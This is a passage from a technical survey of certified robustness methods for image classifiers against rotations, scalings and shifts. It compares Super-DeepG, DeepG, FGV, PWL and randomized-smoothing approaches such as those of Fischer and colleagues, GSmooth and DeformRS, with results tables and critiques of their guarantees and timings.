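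In the first row, the slopes to the other two samples are (0.79 − 0.98)/0.4 = −0.475 and (0.44 − 0.98)/0.6 = −0.9, so the line's slope can be at most −0.9. In the second row, no slope satisfies both limits. The remaining candidates are the same line, which Balunović and colleagues also got from a linear program with five samples.

With several parameters, the line becomes a flat surface, and Super-DeepG looks for a surface that touches one more sample than there are parameters. It tries all groups of that size. For a two-dimensional shift with ten samples, there are 120 groups of three.

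Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues found that ten samples were enough for rotations. In most of their tests, DeepG's settings called for 1,000. On MNIST with 6-degree pieces, using more than ten brought no major improvement, and on half-degree pieces the number of samples made no difference.

### A fixed grid in place of the search

Each step of DeepG's branch-and-bound search depends on the previous result, so the search is poorly suited to a graphics processor. Super-DeepG instead cuts the piece into N equal cells and evaluates the gap between the curve and the line at the centre of every cell in a single pass.

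If the piece has width W and the gap has Lipschitz constant L, the gap inside a cell can be at most L·W/(2N) smaller than at its centre. Super-DeepG therefore shifts the lower line by

(smallest gap at any centre) − L·W/(2N).

The second term plays the part of DeepG's tolerance ε, so the grid is at least as precise as the search if

N ≥ L·W/(2ε).

In the example, L = 5.5, W = 0.785 and ε = 0.02, which gives N = 108. The smallest gap is about −0.08, in the cell next to φ = 0, where the line is too high. The shift is −0.08 − 0.02 = −0.10, and the final line is 0.97 − 0.9φ, the same as DeepG's.

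Real images need more cells when the pieces are wide and the tolerance is small. For MNIST rotations, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues used 14,500 cells for a 6-degree piece with ε = 0.0001, and 247 for a 1-degree piece with ε = 0.001. They tighten the shift further by computing a separate Lipschitz constant for each cell, using code from PWL.

The number of cells grows quickly with the number of parameters. At 100 cells per parameter, a shift in two directions needs 10,000 cells and a combination of four one-parameter transformations needs 100 million. The published tests cover rotation, scaling and shear one at a time, and shifts in two directions, but none of DeepG's three- and four-parameter combinations.

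### Super-DeepG against DeepG

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues ran both programs on DeepG's networks, with the first 100 test images and the same pieces. Super-DeepG passes its bounds to CROWN or to a faster variant that partly uses intervals. The percentages are certified accuracies, and the times for Super-DeepG come from runs with ten samples where the test includes one.

| Images and transformation | DeepG | Super-DeepG | Seconds per image, DeepG | Seconds per image, Super-DeepG |
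|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30°, pieces of 6° | 86% | 86% | 48.38 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, rotation 30°, pieces of 1° | 98% | 98% | 210.72 | 0.40 |
| MNIST, shift 1 pixel each way | 98% | 98% | 460.93 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10°, pieces of 1° | 65% | 65% | 2,389.70 | 1.90 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling 1% | 69% | 75% | 248.13 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, shear 2% | 69% | 69% | 278.29 | 0.18 |

Few images remain that could still be certified for rotation. On MNIST with 1-degree pieces, both programs certify every image that the network classifies correctly. For nearly all the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images that remain uncertified, random trials by Balunović and colleagues had already found a rotation that makes the network misclassify the image.

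### Super-DeepG against FGV

FGV, the interval verifier of Yang and colleagues, is a harder competitor because it also runs on a graphics processor. On the networks that CGT had trained for FGV, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues adjusted Super-DeepG's pieces until the two programs certified about the same share of images, then compared times:

| Network trained with CGT | FGV | Super-DeepG | Seconds per image, FGV | Seconds per image, Super-DeepG |
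|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 94.2% | 94.3% | 0.0020 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 63.2% | 63.1% | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation 5° | 13.1% | 13.0% | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Tiny ImageNet, scaling 2% | 15.2% | 15.9% | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Tiny ImageNet, shear 2% | 18.7% | 19.4% | 0.17 | 0.54 |

FGV is 85 times as fast as Super-DeepG on MNIST and up to three times as fast on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the times are nearly equal, although FGV must split the 20-degree range into 100,000 pieces and Super-DeepG into only 1,600.

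The result is very different on DeepG's own CIFAR-10 network, which had no training with interval bounds. For rotations within 10 degrees:

| Program | Width of a piece | Number of pieces | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | 0.002° | 10,000 | 6% | 0.57 |
| FGV | 0.0002° | 100,000 | 19% | 5.39 |
| FGV | 0.00002° | 1 million | 23% | 44.4 |
| FGV | 0.000002° | 10 million | 23% | 443 |
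| Super-DeepG | 1° | 20 | 65% | 1.90 |

FGV levels off in the same way on DeepG's MNIST network for rotations within 30 degrees, at 70%, where Super-DeepG reaches 98%.

Rounding is a likely reason that FGV levels off so early, although Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues don't discuss it. In exact arithmetic FGV should level off later, because the intervals shrink towards single values as the pieces shrink, and interval arithmetic on single values is exact. In 32-bit arithmetic, the standard for neural networks, neighbouring numbers near 10 are about 0.000001 apart. A piece 0.000002 degrees wide therefore spans only about two of these gaps, and cutting it further can't narrow the intervals much.

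On the Tiny ImageNet network from the 2024 verification competition, which had no geometric training, Super-DeepG certified 18 of 100 images for rotations within 5 degrees, taking 3.73 seconds per image. FGV certified 10, took more than 10 seconds per image, and ran out of memory with finer pieces. The two programs certified almost the same number of images for scaling (36 and 35) and shear (48 and 47), but Super-DeepG took about a third of the time.

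These numbers weaken the case for training a network around a fast, imprecise verifier. The competition network has more than twice the clean accuracy of the CGT network in the table above, and its certified accuracy is higher for all three transformations. For shears within 2%, its certified accuracy is 48% against 19%, and CGT's larger Wide ResNet was also far behind. The competition network may have had other training that makes it easy to verify. The CGT figures come from the whole test set of 10,000 images, but a gap this large is hard to explain by the choice of images alone.

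### How fair the timings are

Super-DeepG ran on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre graphics processor, while DeepG ran on an older 20-core processor inside a software container. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that their times for DeepG are longer than the original ones. For the same rotations and certified accuracies, DeepG took 2,390 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 48 on MNIST in their rerun, compared with the 78 and 19 seconds that Yang and colleagues had measured.

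With the faster DeepG times, Super-DeepG's speed advantage shrinks from a factor of about 1,260 to 41 on CIFAR-10 and from about 370 to 150 on MNIST. The tests don't include a run of Super-DeepG on an ordinary processor, so it is unclear how much of the remaining advantage comes from the new formulas and how much from the hardware.

The comparison with PWL is weaker still. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues couldn't run PWL, which depends on a separate program for its mixed-integer problems, so they copied its results from the paper. For MNIST rotations within 30 degrees they list:

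| Program | Width of a piece | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWL | 6° | 91% | 28.3 |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86% | 1.14 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98% | 0.40 |

Batten and colleagues did not use a graphics processor. They also describe their test as ten problems of 3 degrees each, which would cover only 30 of the 60 degrees between −30 and 30. The 3 may be a slip for 6, which would cover the whole range, but if it is correct, PWL's result applies to only half the range. There is no result for PWL with 1-degree pieces, so the table shows that Super-DeepG with narrow pieces beats PWL with wide ones, but that PWL proves more when the pieces are the same width.

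The small samples mainly make the absolute percentages uncertain. With 100 images, the 95% confidence interval for a result of 18% runs from about 11% to 27%. Differences between two programs on the same 100 images are more reliable, because an unusually hard set of images affects both. The gap between FGV's 23% and Super-DeepG's 65% is far too large to be chance, but the one-image difference for scaling or shear on Tiny ImageNet is not evidence of a difference in precision.

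### Why narrow pieces won

Batten and colleagues designed PWL to avoid splitting. They argue that because every piece needs its own verifier run, it is faster to solve a few small linear programs for a better bound and then run the verifier once. This is reasonable when the verifier is as slow as VENUS. But CROWN on a graphics processor processes all 60 one-degree pieces of an MNIST image in a total of 0.40 seconds, so avoiding splitting no longer saves time.

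Splitting also tightens the region more than bending does. Suppose a pixel's brightness follows a parabola that bulges upwards. The tightest single-line bounds are a tangent above the curve and, below it, the line that joins its ends. Adding one bend to the upper bound removes a quarter of the area between them. No number of bends can remove more than a third, because the lower line can't follow the curve. Cutting the range in half removes three quarters of the area, and cutting it into six equal pieces removes 97%.

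A better verifier doesn't remove this limit. PWL's region is convex, so it contains the double exposures that Mohapatra and colleagues described, and if the network misclassifies one, VENUS correctly reports a counterexample. When the pieces are narrow, each region contains only averages of versions at nearly the same angle, which still look like the original image.

FGV's use of 10 million pieces on CIFAR-10 shows that narrow pieces alone are not enough. Super-DeepG needs only 20 because its linear bounds preserve how pixel values depend on the angle, which intervals discard.

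The advantage of splitting could shrink when several parameters vary at once. Splitting each of four parameters into six pieces gives 1,296 combinations, and each needs its own four-dimensional grid. Neither successor's paper includes DeepG's four-parameter MNIST test, which left most images undecided and would be a good test of both methods.

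## Randomized smoothing over angles and shifts

DeepG and its successors carry bounds through the network layer by layer, which becomes too slow or too imprecise on the large networks that full-size photographs need. Fischer and colleagues instead used randomized smoothing, which works with a base classifier of any size. They presented the method at the 2020 NeurIPS conference and released a corrected version of the paper in August 2021 because a bug in their code had affected the published figures. The results below come from the corrected version unless stated otherwise.

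### Noise on the angle

Basic smoothing adds random noise to every pixel, whereas Fischer and colleagues add it to the rotation angle. Their smoothed classifier g returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to output when the picture is rotated by a random angle β, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Suppose for now that rotations compose exactly, so that turning a picture by γ and then by β gives the same picture as turning it once by β + γ. Let pA be the probability of the most frequent class and pB that of the runner-up. The theorem is that g returns the same class for the picture rotated by any angle γ with

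|γ| < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

This is the formula for pixel noise, except that σ and the result are now in degrees.

The proof also carries over. Rotating the image by γ before g receives it means that the total angle β + γ follows a normal distribution centred on γ instead of 0. The base classifier's answer at each total angle stays the same, and only the frequency of the angles changes. With σ = 30 degrees, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the worst possible base classifier is right at every angle below 38 degrees and wrong at every angle above. Increasing γ moves the centre of the distribution towards that threshold, and at γ = 38 degrees the classifier is wrong at half of the random angles.

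For a shift, γ is a pair of numbers and |γ| is the length of the shift, so the certified set is a disc. If the noise has a different standard deviation in each direction, the disc becomes an ellipse. The theorem also applies to scaling, because applying two scalings in turn adds the logarithms of their scale factors.

The theorem doesn't cover a rotation combined with a shift, because the result depends on which comes first. It therefore also leaves out the combinations of three and four transformations on which Balunović and colleagues tested DeepG. *GSmooth* (2022) criticises the method for working only on simple transformations with convenient mathematical properties.

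### From votes to degrees

To estimate pA, the program draws random angles and counts the base classifier's answers. Suppose it draws 50 angles with σ = 30 degrees and the classifier returns "frog" every time. If the true probability of "frog" were p, this would happen with probability p⁵⁰, which is about 0.005 at p = 0.90. A permitted failure probability of 0.005 therefore gives a lower bound on pA of about 0.90.

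Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter assign all the remaining probability to the runner-up, so pB = 1 − pA, and the formula simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). This gives 30 × 1.28, or about 38 degrees. The same calculation for other counts shows how much each vote matters:

| Angles with the same answer | Lower bound on pA | Certified angle |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 0.90 | 38° |
| 49 of 50 | 0.86 | 32° |
| 48 of 50 | 0.83 | 28° |
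| 200 of 200 | 0.97 | 58° |

With 50 samples, a certificate for 30 degrees allows one deviating answer but not two.

These certified angles are still too large for real rotations, because interpolation introduces errors that the program has to bound. Fischer and colleagues compute that bound only for an attacker who rotates the picture by at most 30 degrees, so they cap the certified angle at 30 degrees.

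### Two rotations are not one rotation

Real transformations don't compose. For example, bilinear interpolation turns the row of pixels 0, 1, 0, 0 into 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 after a shift of half a pixel, and into 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 after another half, but a single shift by one pixel gives 0, 0, 1, 0. The difference between the two results is the interpolation error, which has an L2 length of 0.61 here. Rotations have the same problem, because every interpolation averages neighbouring pixels and two of them blur the picture more than one.

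The simplest version of the method, BaseSPT, ignores this error and gives no guarantee, but it works well against random attacks. Fischer and colleagues applied it to ordinary networks without retraining them, using 1,000 random transformations per image. For rotations within 30 degrees, accuracy under attack rose from 26% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 56% to 76% on ImageNet. For MNIST shifts of up to 4 pixels, it rose from 3% to 53%. However, the attack used the transformations that were worst for the base classifier, and an attack aimed at the smoothed classifier might reduce accuracy further.

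They also checked whether the angle from the theorem holds when one ignores the interpolation error. For each of 30 images per dataset, they computed the supposedly certified angle and tried 100 random rotations within it. They found violations for 14 of the 30 CIFAR-10 images, one ImageNet image and no MNIST images. For shifts, they again found violations for 14 CIFAR-10 images.

Blacking out the area outside a circle reduced the number of violations for CIFAR-10 rotations to 10. Fischer and colleagues then replaced the two successive rotations with a single rotation by the combined angle, which they could do only because they knew the attacker's angle. This eliminated all the violations, as expected from the theorem.

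### A second smoothing with pixel noise

A guarantee requires an upper bound E on the L2 norm of the interpolation error. If the classifier inside the smoothing gave the same answer for any two images within L2 distance E of each other, the error could not change a vote, and the theorem would hold as if rotations composed exactly. Smoothing with pixel noise certifies robustness within an L2 distance, so Fischer and colleagues first smooth the classifier with pixel noise, then smooth the result over the transformations.

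For each random angle, the program rotates the picture and makes thousands of copies with different pixel noise. It runs the base classifier on all the copies and computes a certified L2 radius from the counts. If the radius is at least E, the vote for this angle goes to the most frequent class. Otherwise the program treats the vote as wrong. It then computes the certified angle from the votes for all the random angles.

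The second smoothing requires the base classifier to give highly consistent predictions under noise. Fischer and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with a noise level of 0.25 and used E = 0.55. At that noise level, the radius reaches 0.55 only if the network returns the same class for at least 98.6% of the noisy copies.

Every step can also fail by chance. The corrected version allows each certificate a 1% total chance of error. Of this, 0.5% covers the pixel-noise certificates for all the random angles together, 0.4% covers the count of votes, and 0.1% covers random angles at which the interpolation error exceeds E. In the example with 50 agreeing votes, these corrections reduce the certified angle from 38.4 to about 37.5 degrees.

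### The vignette and the blur

Rotating an image by 30 degrees and then back cuts off its corners and leaves black areas in their place, whereas a single rotation by the combined angle of 0 degrees keeps the corners intact. This would make the interpolation error far too large to absorb, so Fischer and colleagues apply a vignette that blacks out everything outside a circle. Even the largest circle that fits in a square image leaves out 21% of its area. For shifts, they use a rectangular vignette.

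Inside the circle, most of the error is in fine detail, because the picture interpolated twice is less sharp than the picture interpolated once. Blurring both pictures removes much of this difference. In the row of pixels above, if the row continues with zeros, replacing each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour reduces the error from 0.61 to 0.15. Fischer and colleagues use a wider blur that averages over 5 by 5 pixels and gives nearer pixels more weight.

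They measured the largest interpolation error in a sample of images with and without each step:

| Images | Neither | Blur only | Vignette only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.51 | 0.36 | 2.47 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.17 | 6.08 | 2.66 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 75.69 | 70.66 | 9.25 | 0.91 |

The vignette makes almost no difference on MNIST, where the corners are already black, but the photographs need both the vignette and the blur. Without the blur, even CIFAR-10 has a remaining error of 2.66. At a noise level of 0.25, covering that error would require a radius of more than ten standard deviations, which no realistic number of samples could establish.

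Both steps are part of the certified classifier, so they don't weaken the guarantee as long as the program applies them to every picture. But they can lower accuracy. On ImageNet, the base classifier gets 38% of test images right without the blur and 32% with it.

A conference reviewer of the paper by Fischer and colleagues objected that the method seemed to depend on many tricks and asked for a comparison in which older methods use them too. An appendix to the paper partly addresses this. On 100 MNIST images, adding the vignette to DeepG raised the number of certified images from 86 to 87. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the number from 65 to 32, and to 23 with a network trained on vignetted images. Leaving the vignette out of DeepG therefore didn't give an unfair advantage to smoothing, which needs the vignette to work.

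### One error bound for a dataset, or one for each image

DistSPT, the version with distributional guarantees, comes in two forms. The first uses a single E for the whole dataset. Fischer and colleagues sample training images and draw random smoothing angles β for each. They then use interval arithmetic to bound the interpolation error over every angle γ the attacker might choose, splitting the range of γ into pieces to tighten the bound. The bound also includes the errors from rounding brightness to 256 levels. They choose an E larger than nearly all of these bounds.

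Next they use 8,000 random smoothing angles to check how often E is large enough on a sample of images. In the published paper, they could conclude with 99.9% confidence that E is large enough for at least 99% of images from the same source. This guarantee applies to the source as a whole, so a user can't tell from it whether a particular image is one of the exceptions.

The second form computes a separate E for each test image. Most images have a much smaller interpolation error than the worst ones, so they need less protection. Fischer and colleagues report better results this way. On CIFAR-10, they could reduce the training noise from 0.25 to 0.12, and the base classifier's clean accuracy rose from 56% to 76%.

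The bounds also depend on the interpolation method. With bicubic interpolation, which uses sixteen pixels instead of four, an E of 0.55 is valid for only 27% of CIFAR-10 images. Covering 99% of them requires an E of 1.10, which is more than the network can tolerate.

Bounding the error over all attack angles took too much computation on ImageNet, so Fischer and colleagues took the largest error among ten random angles from the attacker's range. An attacker who searches for an angle with an unusually large error could exceed E, so the ImageNet certificates formally hold only against random rotations. Fischer and colleagues found that the two ways of computing the error gave similar values, but this does not prove that E bounds the error at every angle. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) therefore treat these results as protection against an attacker who tries ten random angles and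 picks the worst.

### The corrected results

The table below shows results for rotations within 30 degrees, using a single E for each dataset. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with only ten classes, and its error bounds are based on the same sampled angles as ImageNet's.

| Images | Random angles | E | Clean accuracy, base classifier | Clean accuracy, smoothed classifier | Certified accuracy at 30° |
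|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 200 | 0.45 | 98% | 89% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.55 | 56% | 31% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 0.55 | 56% | 32% | 25% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 50 | 1.20 | 78% | 74% | 61% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 50 | 1.35 | 78% | 64% | 50% |
| ImageNet | 50 | 0.95 | 38% | 30% | 12% |
| ImageNet | 50 | 1.35 | 38% | 16% | 6% |

Most of the accuracy loss occurs before rotation plays a role. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier gets only about a third of the test images right, because the base classifier must tolerate strong noise and the program counts every vote with a radius below E as wrong. Certified accuracy therefore can't exceed 32% at any angle. DeepG certified 65% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations within 10 degrees, and did so with certainty. DeepG can also do better than smoothing on MNIST at 30 degrees, where Fischer and colleagues put its certified accuracy at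 87%, or 97% with finer pieces.

Smoothing has the advantage on large images. Certified accuracy on Restricted ImageNet is more than twice that on CIFAR-10, although the images have many times more pixels and E is twice as large. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the quality of the base classifier limits the method, not the size of the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had argued that size might not hurt because a high-resolution image remains recognisable under stronger pixel noise than a small one. The noise level in training was 0.5 for the two ImageNet datasets, twice the level for CIFAR-10. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, however, the base classifier is right on only 38% of the images, half the accuracy of a standard network.

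A larger E makes the certificate valid for more images but harder to obtain. On ImageNet, raising E from 0.95 to 1.35 halves certified accuracy.

Linyi Li and Maurice Weber, who worked on TSS, had pointed out the bug in the original program. The published paper reported smoothed-classifier accuracies of 97% on MNIST and 54% to 56% on CIFAR-10. After the correction, they were 89% on MNIST and 31% to 32% on CIFAR-10. Fischer and colleagues also changed the base classifiers, so the bug may not explain the whole difference.

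The introduction of the published paper reports a provable accuracy of 73% on Restricted ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees. But a quarter of the certified angles in that experiment were 12 degrees or less, so at most 55% of the images can have been certified for the full range. By that measure, the corrected figure of 61% is no worse than the original result.

The published paper reported 95% certified accuracy on MNIST when the attacker could shift images by up to 2 pixels along each axis, but this figure predates the correction. For a quarter of the images, the certified radius was at most 2.41 pixels. The largest diagonal shifts are 2.83 pixels long, so the certificates for these images do not cover them.

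### What the double smoothing costs

Smoothing twice multiplies the number of samples. With 50 random rotations and 15,000 noisy copies of each, certifying one CIFAR-10 image takes 750,000 evaluations of the network. With 200 rotations, it takes 3 million. Fischer and colleagues used a computer with two graphics cards:

| Images | Random angles | Noisy copies per angle | Network evaluations per image | Seconds per image |
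|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 200 | 10,000 | 2,000,000 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 15,000 | 750,000 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 15,000 | 3,000,000 | 351 |
| ImageNet | 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 100 |

At 90 seconds per image, certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take more than ten days. Users also wait this long for every certified prediction, and another NeurIPS reviewer listed the number of samples as a weakness.

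The base classifier needs special training too. During training, Fischer and colleagues rotate the images at random and attack the smoothed classifier with pixel changes. On ImageNet, training took 2.5 hours per pass through the data on six graphics cards, or more than nine days for 90 passes.

The computation that smoothing needs doesn't grow with the width of the parameter range. A verifier that splits the range needs three times as many pieces of the same size for 30 degrees as for 10, whereas smoothing can use the same number of samples with a larger σ. Allowing shifts in two directions doesn't multiply the number of samples either.

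Later statistical work could reduce the computation. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) replaces the fixed number of samples with confidence sequences, which stay valid however often the program checks the count, so it can stop as soon as the answer is clear. The second smoothing seems well suited to this because it only has to decide whether a radius exceeds E. If the network agrees on 90% of the noisy copies when 98.6% is required, a few hundred copies are enough to reject the vote, and the other 14,000 or so are unnecessary.

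### Certifying an image that may already be rotated

The certified accuracies above come from test images in their original position, so they indicate how often a new image will keep its class when it is rotated. In use, however, a classifier may receive an image that has already been rotated, and the user wants to know whether the original would have been given the same class.

For pixel noise, the two questions have the same answer. If the received picture is within 0.5 of the original, a certificate of radius 0.5 around the received picture also covers the original. This fails for rotations because turning the received picture back does not restore the original pixels. A DeepG certificate for the received picture covers further rotations of that picture, but the original is not one of them.

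Fischer and colleagues address this with IndivSPT, which gives a guarantee for each individual picture. The user assumes only that the unknown rotation lies within some range, such as 10 degrees each way. The program computes a region of pixel values containing every original that could have produced the received picture, then bounds the interpolation error over the whole region. If this bound is at most E and the certified angle covers the assumed range, the classifier gives the original and the received picture the same class.

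#### Recovering the possible originals

Each pixel of the received picture is a weighted average of four original pixels. Suppose it has brightness p′, and one of the four has the unknown brightness p and the weight w. The weights add up to 1, so the other three contribute between 0 and 1 − w. It follows that

1 − (1 − p′)/w ≤ p ≤ p′/w.

The angle is unknown, so w is also unknown. Both bounds are loosest when w is smallest, which happens when the source point is as far as possible from the pixel.

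Fischer and colleagues demonstrate this with the pixel at (5, 1) and rotations between 23 and 26 degrees. The earlier interval calculation for this pixel places the source point in a box from 4.06 to 4.21 horizontally and from 2.85 to 3.11 vertically. Neighbouring pixels are two units apart in their coordinates, so the original pixel at (3, 3) is one of the four neighbours of every point in this box, with a weight of at least 0.37. If the received pixel has a brightness of 0.90, the original must have been at least 1 − 0.10/0.37, or about 0.73. Any darker value would leave the received pixel below 0.90 even if the other three neighbours were white.

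Several received pixels depend on the same original pixel, and each gives an interval for it. The program keeps only the values that lie in all of these intervals. It can then repeat the calculation, using the new intervals for the neighbouring pixels instead of the full range from 0 to 1. The first few repetitions narrow the intervals a lot and later ones very little, so Fischer and colleagues stop after ten.

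They also split the range of possible rotations into pieces and compute the possible original images for each. In many pieces, at least one pixel has no brightness value that satisfies all the conditions. The received image can't have come from a rotation in such a piece, so the program discards the piece, which saves time and tightens the bound.

#### Results for individual images

Fischer and colleagues tested IndivSPT on 1,000 MNIST images with three attacked versions of each. The attack again tried 100 random rotations, this time within 10 degrees, and kept the one that was worst for the base classifier. The smoothed classifier was right on 82% of the attacked images. For 81%, the program certified that the original has the same class. The paper doesn't make clear whether this is a share of all attacked images or only of the correctly classified ones, in which case it would be 66% of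 all attacked images. Bounding the error took 0.26 seconds per image, and the smoothing took 25 seconds.

The test on shifts of up to 1 pixel in each direction used 100 images. The smoothed classifier correctly classified 75% of the attacked versions, and the program certified a radius of at least 1 pixel for 59%. Bounding the error took 14 seconds, much longer than for rotations, because the program could discard fewer pieces. A radius of 1 doesn't cover the whole range of the attack. A shift by one pixel in both directions has a length of 1.41, and about a fifth of the square of possible shifts lies outside the disc of radius 1. Some of the 59% may therefore lack a certificate against the largest diagonal shifts.

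The individual guarantee needs the vignette even on MNIST, because the program has no information about the pixels the rotation pushed out of the frame and must allow for any brightness there. Without the blur, the share of certified images falls to 11%.

On ImageNet, the computed error bounds are around 40, but the smoothing can absorb at most about 2. Some pixels in the reconstructed originals keep very wide intervals, even though a person can easily recognise the picture. The formula for p suggests why handwritten digits are easier. A received pixel that is nearly black or nearly white gives a lot of information about its neighbours, but one with a brightness of 0.5 gives none in the first pass about any original pixel with a weight of 0.5 or less. Photographs consist mostly of intermediate values.

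## Smoothing for transformations without a convenient formula

Smoothing is simplest when a transformation is resolvable, meaning that applying it twice gives the same picture as applying it once with a combined parameter. Brightness changes are resolvable. Rotation and scaling are not, because they involve interpolation. TSS, a smoothing method by Li and colleagues, therefore certifies them by adding noise to the pixels at many sampled angles or scale factors and bounding how much the picture can change in between. Zoom blur, the streaks that appear when a camera zooms during the exposure, has no closed formula.

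### A network that imitates the transformation

*GSmooth* trains a neural network, called the surrogate, to imitate the transformation, and derives the certificate from that network. Given a picture x and a parameter γ, such as an angle, the surrogate computes

τ(γ, x) = H(F₁(γ) + F₂(x)).

F₂ turns the picture into a list of numbers, its code. F₁ turns the parameter into a list of the same length, and H turns the sum of the two lists back into a picture. H is a U-Net, a type of network common in image processing, while F₁ and F₂ have only a few layers. The surrogate learns from randomly transformed pictures.

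The surrogate transforms a picture by adding a term to its code. Suppose an attacker rotates the picture by γ and the smoothing then rotates it by a random angle β. If the attack changed the code by exactly F₁(γ) and F₁ were linear, the two additions would combine into F₁(γ + β), and the attack would only shift the centre of the random angles, as in ordinary smoothing. But H turns the attacked code into a picture and F₂ then encodes that picture again, so the code also changes in ways that no value of β can reproduce.

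The method covers this remainder with a second kind of noise, added to every number of the code. The attack then moves the centres of two normal distributions. Write σ₁ for the standard deviation of the random parameter, σ₂ for that of the noise on the code, and r for the largest rate at which the remainder grows with γ. The certified range is

R = (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) / (2M), with M = √(1/σ₁² + r²/σ₂²).

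When r = 0, this is the earlier formula, which gives a range of 0.64 for σ₁ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. If r is 0.2 instead, the range falls to 0.45 with σ₂ = 0.1 and to 0.57 with σ₂ = 0.2. More noise on the code therefore widens the range, as long as the base classifier still recognises the picture. In a test with rotational blur on CIFAR-10, raising one of the two noise levels from 0.10 to 0.25 cut certified accuracy from 48.4% to 18.3%.

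### Whether the proof covers the surrogate's error

The range R applies to the surrogate's pictures, which differ slightly from real rotated ones. *GSmooth* proves that if the surrogate's picture is always within an L2 distance ε of the real one, the range for the real transformation is at least R·(1 − A·ε), where A depends on the surrogate but not on the classifier.

The paper states that its results include this correction, but it gives no values for ε or A. Training makes the surrogate's error small on random examples but doesn't bound it for every picture and angle. The derivation also assumes that two pictures that are close together change at nearly the same rate with the angle. That doesn't follow, because a small error can still vary quickly from one angle to the next.

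Another gap is that M depends on the largest remainder over the whole parameter range, which the program estimates by numerical search. If the search misses the true maximum, the certified range comes out too large. The certificates are therefore weaker than a proof about real rotations, even before accounting for the usual sampling error.

Under an attack using rotations within 10 degrees, the smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier kept 68.4% accuracy, consistent with the certified 65.6%. An ordinary network kept 65.4% under the same attack, so smoothing added little robustness to rotation. Under an attack using shifts, the smoothed classifier kept 87.5% accuracy, compared with 4.2% for the ordinary network.

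### Results beside TSS

The comparison with TSS is fair in most respects. Both methods certify the image that the classifier receives after the attack, and the tests use the same ranges, datasets and basic architectures.

| Images | Transformation | Certified accuracy, GSmooth | Certified accuracy, TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation 50° | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation 10° | 65.6% | 70.6% |
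| CIFAR-100 | rotation 10° | 33.2% | 36.7% |
| MNIST | scaling 30% | 95.9% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | scaling 30% | 54.3% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | scaling 30% | 31.2% | 37.8% |
| MNIST | shift 8 pixels | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | shift 20 pixels | 82.2% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | shift 20 pixels | 42.2% | 41.3% |

The noise on the code had a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.4, chosen by performance. The paper doesn't list the noise on the angle, scale or shift for these rows.

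TSS is better in every row for rotation and scaling, which *GSmooth* attributes to the more elaborate bound that TSS uses for rotation. Shifts need no surrogate because both methods treat them as resolvable. That treatment is exact only for whole-pixel shifts that lose no pixels at the edge, such as circular shifts. With a black border, a 20-pixel shift would push more than half of a 32-pixel-wide image out of the frame.

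The surrogate is more useful where no competing method applies. On CIFAR-10, GSmooth certified 44.6% of images for zoom blur, 45.3% for pixelation and 25.0% for defocus blur.

### Adding noise before the picture is interpolated

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) avoids the interpolation error by applying both the attacker's deformation and the smoothing deformation to the coordinates from which it reads the pixels, then interpolating once. If the attacker chooses γ and the smoothing draws β, the base classifier sees the original picture deformed once with the parameter γ + β. The smoothed classifier averages the class scores over many values of β.

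Because the two parameters add up before any interpolation, the transformation doesn't have to be resolvable. For normally distributed noise, the certified range follows from the same formula as in ordinary smoothing. For a single parameter with uniform noise between −λ and λ, the certificate is

|γ| ≤ λ · (pA − pB).

With λ = 54 degrees, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, this certifies 43 degrees.

### What happens to a picture that arrives already rotated

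Suppose an attacker rotates a photograph by 10 degrees and sends only the result. The classifier draws a random angle of 5 degrees and rotates what it received, so the picture has been interpolated twice. The DeformRS theorem applies to rotating the original once by 15 degrees, which the classifier can't do because it doesn't have the original. The certificate therefore doesn't cover a picture that the attacker has already resampled.

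Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker can only change the parameters of the deformation. They consider this realistic for simulators and generative models, where an attacker may control an object's pose but not the finished image. This restriction is serious for ordinary photographs, because Fischer and colleagues had already found that ignoring interpolation error invalidated nearly half of the CIFAR-10 certificates they checked.

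The published comparisons need the same caution. Alfarra and colleagues say that their results share a threat model with Semantify-NN but are not directly comparable with those of DeepG, TSS, or Fischer and colleagues. They report 91.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for rotations within 10 degrees, against 21.8% for Semantify-NN. However, Semantify-NN certifies an ordinary network that classifies the rotated picture without rotating it again, so its proof does cover a picture that arrives already rotated.

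### Results for DeformRS

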